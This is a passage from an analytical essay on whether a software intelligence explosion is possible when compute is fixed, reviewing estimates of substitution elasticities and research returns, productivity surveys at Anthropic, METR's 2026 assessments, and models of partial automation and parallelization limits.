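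The raw-compute estimate is less robust than its standard error suggests. When only data from 2020 onward are used, σ falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, it falls to 0.89. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. It corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12, within Davidson's range, and with equal weights it implies a ceiling of roughly 325 times today's pace. Neither 1.49 nor 0.89 is statistically distinguishable from 1.

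Both versions also assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs. A commenter on an early draft guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would speed up its progress by 1.5 times and doubling its chips by 1.18 times, yet the company spent more on chips. If that is right, something other than cost, perhaps the difficulty of hiring quickly, was limiting its staff numbers. Like the manufacturing estimates, these estimates concern extra people, not better or faster ones.

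When Whitfill and Wu first posted the analysis, they leaned toward the near-frontier version. They reasoned that if raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed σ so much. They later co-authored Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which calls the findings inconclusive.

### If experiments also become cheaper

In Whitfill and Wu's equation, better algorithms increase the number of AI researchers but not the number of experiments. Another commenter objected, as Davidson had, that more efficient software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same compute. In that case, the condition for an explosion is again r above 1, whatever the value of σ. Whitfill agreed and said the objection had changed his view.

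The discussion then turned to whether training efficiency and inference efficiency would improve together. Experiments mostly involve training models, while running AI researchers requires inference, and progress in one may not carry over to the other. If σ is below 1, the slower of the two limits the overall rate of progress. An explosion is still possible, but only if returns are high enough in both.

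The reply works only for raw compute, because efficiency gains cancel out of K/T unless the company stops pushing the frontier. Accepting the reply also lowers the estimate of σ. If algorithms were making experiments cheaper all along, the effective price of compute fell faster than Whitfill and Wu assumed, and the companies' response was smaller relative to that drop.

### What fixed compute does to r

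Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill addressed the question by estimating r in a late-2025 post for Epoch AI, using paper counts to measure research effort. Chan and colleagues use the post's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide: 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models.

Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate from OpenAI's own inputs since late 2022. If software improves at a steady rate, r equals the growth of software divided by the growth of research inputs, with each input weighted by its contribution. They put software progress at about 3-fold a year, compute growth at 3.7-fold and staff growth at 2.3-fold. In natural logarithms these are 1.1, 1.3 and 0.85. For the weight on compute they used its share of research spending, which was 59% on a simple reading of OpenAI's 2024 budget and about 75% after adjustments,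 and settled on 0.67. This gives

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

That figure describes what happens when compute and labor both grow. During an SIE only labor grows, and under Cobb-Douglas 1% more labor adds only 0.33% to research effort, so every estimate of r must be divided by about three. The lab-based figure drops to 0.32, and the range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.63. At 0.63, each doubling of software takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, as happens when progress fizzles in Eth and Davidson's toy model. If σ is below 1, the reduction is larger, because compute's effective weight rises toward 1 as labor grows.

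Experiments that need less compute do not offset this division. Under Cobb-Douglas, they affect progress in the same way as ideas that are easier to find, and the historical growth rates already reflect that effect. A higher starting value of r could offset it. Davidson and Houlden's initial r of 4, which includes gains from post-training and new capabilities, would still be 1.3 after division by three. On the lab-based figures, r would stay above 1 only if software had been improving more than about 33-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold a year for all training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, so such a rate is possible but well above the central estimate.

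Ho and Whitfill mention two other reasons why r might be higher. First, OpenAI draws on research done elsewhere, and academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than its own. Counting them would lower input growth and raise r, though perhaps not by much if few outside ideas work at frontier scale. Second, in the model, progress only adds more AI researchers, when in reality it would also make them smarter. Unlimited copies of GPT-2 would be of little use, and one much better researcher might be worth more than many average ones. But if output should also be measured by intelligence, which may have grown more slowly than efficiency, r could be lower.

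### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill concluded that further analysis of existing data would add little, and proposed experiments. One would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how much they discover. Others would measure how much of software progress comes from better data, and test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Testing algorithms at frontier scale is expensive because it requires frontier training runs.

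In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still wanted, among other data, results from trials that randomize the amounts of labor and experimental compute. They suggested using AI labor instead of human labor to reduce the cost. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

The closest thing to such a test is a July 2026 study by the evaluation group METR, which Cunningham and colleagues describe. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains leveled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 per 1% speedup. The agents' budget covered both their own running costs and their experiments, so they seem to have run out of good ideas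 rather than compute. The result comes from a single run and is better evidence about 2026 agents than about σ.

### Whether the best algorithms need large runs

Another way to test the near-frontier objection is to ask which past discoveries would have been possible with little compute. Josephson (2025) argued in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the most valuable ones needed a lot of compute. The post draws on *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, in which Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature and sorted advances by whether they help at every scale or mainly at large ones. They measured each advance by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the advance reduces the compute needed for a given performance.

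The transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, had a gain of 20 to 50, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, had one of 7 to 11. Both gains depended on scale, while advances that helped at every scale, such as layer normalization and rotary position embeddings, had gains of about 1.7. Josephson estimates that scale-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

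The team's own experiments only slightly support this. The team trained models of about 50 and 110 million parameters with and without several of the methods.

| Method | Expected to depend on scale? | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | yes | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | yes | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | no | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | no | 1.87 | 1.35 |

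The scale-dependent methods improved with size, as expected, but never overtook the baseline. The other methods helped less in the larger model, although their gains were not supposed to depend on size. Two model sizes this close together cannot establish a trend, and the tests did not cover mixture-of-experts models or the transformer's advantage over older designs, which together account for most of the 99%.

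Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that came before them, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. By contrast, the improvements to transformers since 2017 that they tested helped about equally at every scale. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and a better division of training compute between model size and data, both scale-dependent changes, explained 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

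As Epoch AI points out, the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, but the conclusion concerns models trained with 10^23, at least 100,000 times as many. If the conclusion holds, much of the apparently steady flow of discoveries was a few old ones becoming more valuable as training runs grew. Progress from that source would stop on fixed hardware, and estimates of r based on the historical rate would be too high.

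Some algorithms help mainly at large scale, but Sanderson and colleagues note that researchers may often first identify them in small experiments. For example, the smaller version of the original transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 operations to train and did at least as well as a rival translation model that had used more than 20 times as many. Josephson concedes that experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips probably give enough signal to find such advances without constant frontier runs. A company with a fixed stock of chips could continue to run experiments of that size.

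Past researchers may also have favored algorithms that benefit from scale because they expected compute to keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers with fixed hardware might instead look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

### Steady growth in compute

In practice, companies would keep adding chips during any acceleration. Forethought's original report presents fixed hardware as the harder case, in which an SIE is still plausible, which suggests that growing hardware would improve the odds. A counter-argument from the online debate is that effective compute grows at the sum of the growth rates of hardware and software efficiency. An explosion requires that sum to keep rising, and hardware that grows by the same percentage every year adds only a constant to it, which makes progress faster without making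 it accelerate.

This leaves out the role of hardware in research, where more chips allow more experiments and more AI researchers. The conclusion still holds on Ho and Whitfill's lab-based figures. With research fully automated and hardware fixed, software progress eventually fades. If compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers both kept growing 3.7-fold a year, software progress would level off at about a sixfold improvement a year. This is about 2.6 doublings a year, compared with 1.6 at the historical threefold rate.

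This could become an explosion if hardware growth accelerated. Chan and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, have this case in mind when they write that AI-driven improvements in hardware would make an intelligence explosion more likely. The hardware feedback loop is slower than the software one because new chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

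## Partly automated research: reported speed-ups and two models from 2026

By 2026 AI was doing part of the work of AI research, and companies had begun to publish figures on how much faster it made them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company gave only to selected partners in April, reports a survey in which technical staff estimated their productivity with the model relative to working without AI. The geometric mean was about four times. *When AI builds itself*, a later Anthropic report, describes a March poll of 130 employees on the company's research teams. The median respondent claimed about four times as much output on projects they would have worked on anyway.

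Anthropic did not conclude that its models were improving four times faster. It put the effect on overall progress at less than twofold.

One reason for the gap is that people judge their own speed-up badly. In a controlled trial that METR ran in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%. The tools have improved a great deal since, but a newer trial could not show by how much. METR (2026) found that many developers now refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI, which probably biases the measured speed-up downward. Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold. METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

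AI also changes which tasks people do. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's software. The supervising engineer estimated that they would have taken a human four years. Without AI, nobody would have spent four years on them, so the time saved overstates their value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported working about 3 times faster but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Meanwhile the tasks that AI does not speed up take a growing share of the time. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law here because human review became a bottleneck once AI was writing most of the code.

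Even a real fourfold gain in labor would not make research four times faster, because the company's supply of chips would not grow with it. Anthropic says that promising ideas still have to be tested at scale.

### From code to research output

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the amount of code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. In a July 2026 note, which gives a personal view that others at METR dispute, Kwa treats a researcher's output as a Cobb-Douglas combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and running experiments. If AI speeds up only the coding, then

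U = M^β,

where U is the factor by which the researcher's output grows, M is the factor by which code grows, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

Kwa then drops the Cobb-Douglas assumption and varies σ. In this calculation, σ measures how easily code can replace a researcher's other work and does not involve compute.

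| σ between code and other work | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The answer barely changes with σ, which measures how easily code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers shift their time away from coding as it gets faster, so they can only have produced eight times as much code if AI made coding enormously faster, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good replacement, they spend most of their day on coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. When σ is zero, code output could at most have doubled, so the eightfold increase is evidence against a strict bottleneck within a researcher's own work.

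All of this assumes that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line written before 2025, which is doubtful. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If the same holds at Anthropic, the true increase in code is 4.4-fold. Together with the assumption that AI helps less with high-stakes code, this lowers U to between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also be writing code that is barely useful, or writing it because it has become fun. After weighing these points, Kwa settles on a central estimate of about 2.5.

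Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a lower figure. It defines the gain as "serial labor acceleration": the factor by which all employees would have to speed up, in everything they do, to make up for losing AI. The best guess for Mythos is 1.55, held with low confidence. To get from labor to progress, the post assumes that the pace of algorithmic research is proportional to

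labor^0.55 × compute^0.45,

and that algorithms account for two-thirds of AI progress, with larger training runs accounting for the rest. Holding compute fixed gives the following results.

| Gain in labor | Pace of algorithmic research | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood Research) | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 (Kwa) | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| 4 (staff survey) | 2.15 | 1.75 |
| 5.3 | 2.50 | 2.00 |

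The exponents are guesses. Redwood Research considers a labor exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with those values a fourfold gain in labor speeds up AI progress by 1.3 or 2.1 times, respectively.

Anthropic's own estimate implies that extra labor speeds up progress much less. The company wrote that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed, or about 40-fold. In the CES formula with equal weights, 40 times the labor only doubles the pace if σ is about 0.5, or about 0.6 if a third of progress comes from larger training runs. Either value is below the 0.7 that Erdil and Barnett borrowed from manufacturing, and would make a software intelligence explosion very difficult. Redwood Research doubts the estimate and suspects that the survey measured a general impression rather than labor in any strict sense. Anthropic has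 not published the calculation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company found a tight compute bottleneck or discounted its own survey.

### Anthropic's overall pace

Productivity figures matter less if one can measure the pace of progress directly. Anthropic measures it with an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. In the April system card, the index was rising 1.86 to 4.3 times faster than before, depending on where Anthropic divided the trend. The company attributed the speed-up to human research, because the people responsible for it said in interviews that the weaker models of the time had given them little help.

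Anthropic's position had shifted by August. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's public risk report described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher value plausible. METR, which read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

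The most recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The company's index gave a figure of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered this to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

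METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, this means AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times. Globaia adds that the gain came mainly from AI assisting researchers, since AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. The public cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

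A doubling of the pace of progress is weaker evidence about the compute objection than it sounds. With four times the labor and fixed compute, the equal-weight CES formula gives a pace of 2.0 under Cobb-Douglas and 1.6 if ρ is −1. METR's range covers both, although the pace has no ceiling under Cobb-Douglas and can never exceed 2 if ρ is −1. The two cases diverge clearly only when labor has grown far more than fourfold.

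Compute was also growing. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But compute still grew steadily. Kwa estimates that it triples every year, which alone raises research input about 1.6-fold a year in Redwood Research's formula. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but this finding is about a company that keeps buying chips. It leaves open what would happen if the supply stopped growing.

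### Acceleration without full automation

Eth and Davidson's argument begins when AI can do every research task. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether progress could keep accelerating while humans still do some of them. In the model, a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of chips divide up a range of tasks. AI can do a share α of the tasks, and better software raises both α and the amount of AI labor that each chip supplies. The tasks are complements, so σ, now the elasticity between tasks, is below 1. However plentiful AI labor becomes, research output cannot exceed

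L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)),

where L is human labor. If σ is zero, this is Amdahl's ceiling: with 90% of tasks automated, output can grow at most tenfold. At Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61, the ceiling is about 370-fold, because abundant AI work partly makes up for the scarce human work.

An SIE therefore requires the human-only share, 1 − α, to shrink fast enough to keep raising the ceiling. AI labor per unit of compute must also grow fast enough, since otherwise AI that can do more tasks on the same chips only divides the same labor among more tasks. Neither can compensate for the other. Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return, similar to r, that must be above 1.

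The return for efficiency is the growth rate of AI labor per unit of compute divided by the growth rate of research labor. In natural logarithms, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86 a year, or about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold annual growth, so the return is 1.07. The first rate is based mainly on how fast the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen, after adjusting for better hardware.

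Capability is harder to measure because no complete list of research tasks exists. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. It had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. The lengths of 96 METR test tasks suggest that each doubling automates about 60% of the work left to humans. The resulting return is 3.45, well above 1. This assumes that length alone determines whether AI can do a task. If some short tasks require judgement that AI lacks, such as deciding which result to trust, the share of work left to humans would shrink more slowly than estimated.

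Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that cover the published estimates. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of draws, only the capability return in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in another 7%. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an SIE. It depends on how wide a range each input gets, and the data come from a period when humans did nearly all the research. The efficiency return is so close to 1 that small changes in the inputs determine whether it is above or below 1.

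The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty. Knowing it would remove 45% of the variance in whether a draw produces an SIE. The share of draws that produce one rises from zero in the fifth with the slowest progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. One of the four estimates behind the 0.92 is only 0.09 a year. This estimate, from Gundlach and colleagues' work, counts only improvements that help equally at every scale. If scale-dependent gains stop on fixed hardware, and the same is true of the cost of running models, the efficiency return would be about 0.1.

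Knowing σ would remove only about 2% of the variance. This does not answer the compute objection, because the model uses compute only to run AI researchers. Tadepalli states that experimental compute "appears nowhere in the model". The model's σ measures how well automated tasks substitute for human ones, not the elasticity between labor and experiments that Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate.

Adding experiments could change the result a great deal. Ho and Whitfill's Cobb-Douglas correction for fixed hardware, with their weight of 0.67 on compute and their growth rate for it of 1.3 a year, lowers the efficiency return from 1.07 to

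0.33 × 0.92 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.86) ≈ 0.26.

Tadepalli's paper is better read as an account of when AI labor would be enough if experiments were not a constraint. It also leaves out a factor that favors a software intelligence explosion, because it treats AI with better research judgement than any human only as a more efficient worker.

### How many researchers can work at once

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, identifies a limit that would remain even with full automation and ample chips. Doubling the number of factories can double output, but doubling the number of research teams may not double discoveries, because two teams can make the same one. Economists' models already allow for some duplication, but they assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up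 progress by the same proportion, however many there are. Trammell considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

AI research has the same problem in two forms. Some calculations in training runs and experiments must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but do not shorten a chain of dependent steps. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Trammell calls the tools for dividing and coordinating research "parallelization technology". Effective research effort is then limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology.

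What happens after full automation depends on how fast the technology improves.

| Improvement in parallelization technology | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | The usual model holds |
| Slower than research inputs, but faster than the technological frontier | An explosion still occurs, but more slowly |
| Only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may be faster, but does not keep accelerating |

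An r above 1 is therefore necessary in this model but no longer sufficient. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion eventually. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than humans, because copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs immediately. That would allow a large one-time increase in how many can work together. The limit also applies to the number of researchers rather than their ability, so more intelligent AI could get around part of it. Faster thinking would shorten the time researchers spend thinking, but a training run would take as long as before.

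Some early evidence suggests that teams of AI agents can divide up research. Anthropic had a group of agents work on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In about a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. The agents, sharing their findings, closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But humans had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, the failure the near-frontier objection predicts. Because the experiment used only one team, it cannot show whether twice as many agents would have done better.

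Trammell proposes to test that by giving progressively larger groups of agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently. Comparing groups over the same period separates the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Researchers could see at what group size additional agents mostly duplicate work, and then whether better coordination tools raise that size. They would also have to give larger groups proportionally more compute for experiments, so that the compute bottleneck doesn't affect the result.

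### Forecasts and the role of compute

Nobody knows how soon AI research will be fully automated. Tadepalli notes that some experts expect it to be almost fully automated within a few years. Redwood Research's post on Mythos tentatively gives a median estimate of five years until AI reaches parity with humans in AI research, which would fall to about two and a half if the fourfold productivity gain were real. The post's author thinks that labor and compute combine roughly according to a Cobb-Douglas function, which sets no ceiling on progress, but trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold. An SIE would involve much larger increases in labor.

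Anthropic thinks it is probably heading for a period in which AI does most of the development work while humans still choose directions and judge results. It says a shortage of chips or energy could stall progress, but considers a stall unlikely. If AI systems began building their own successors, Anthropic expects the pace would depend entirely on available compute, or on how quickly the systems found more efficient algorithms. A software intelligence explosion would have to come from better algorithms alone, because its hardware is fixed by definition.
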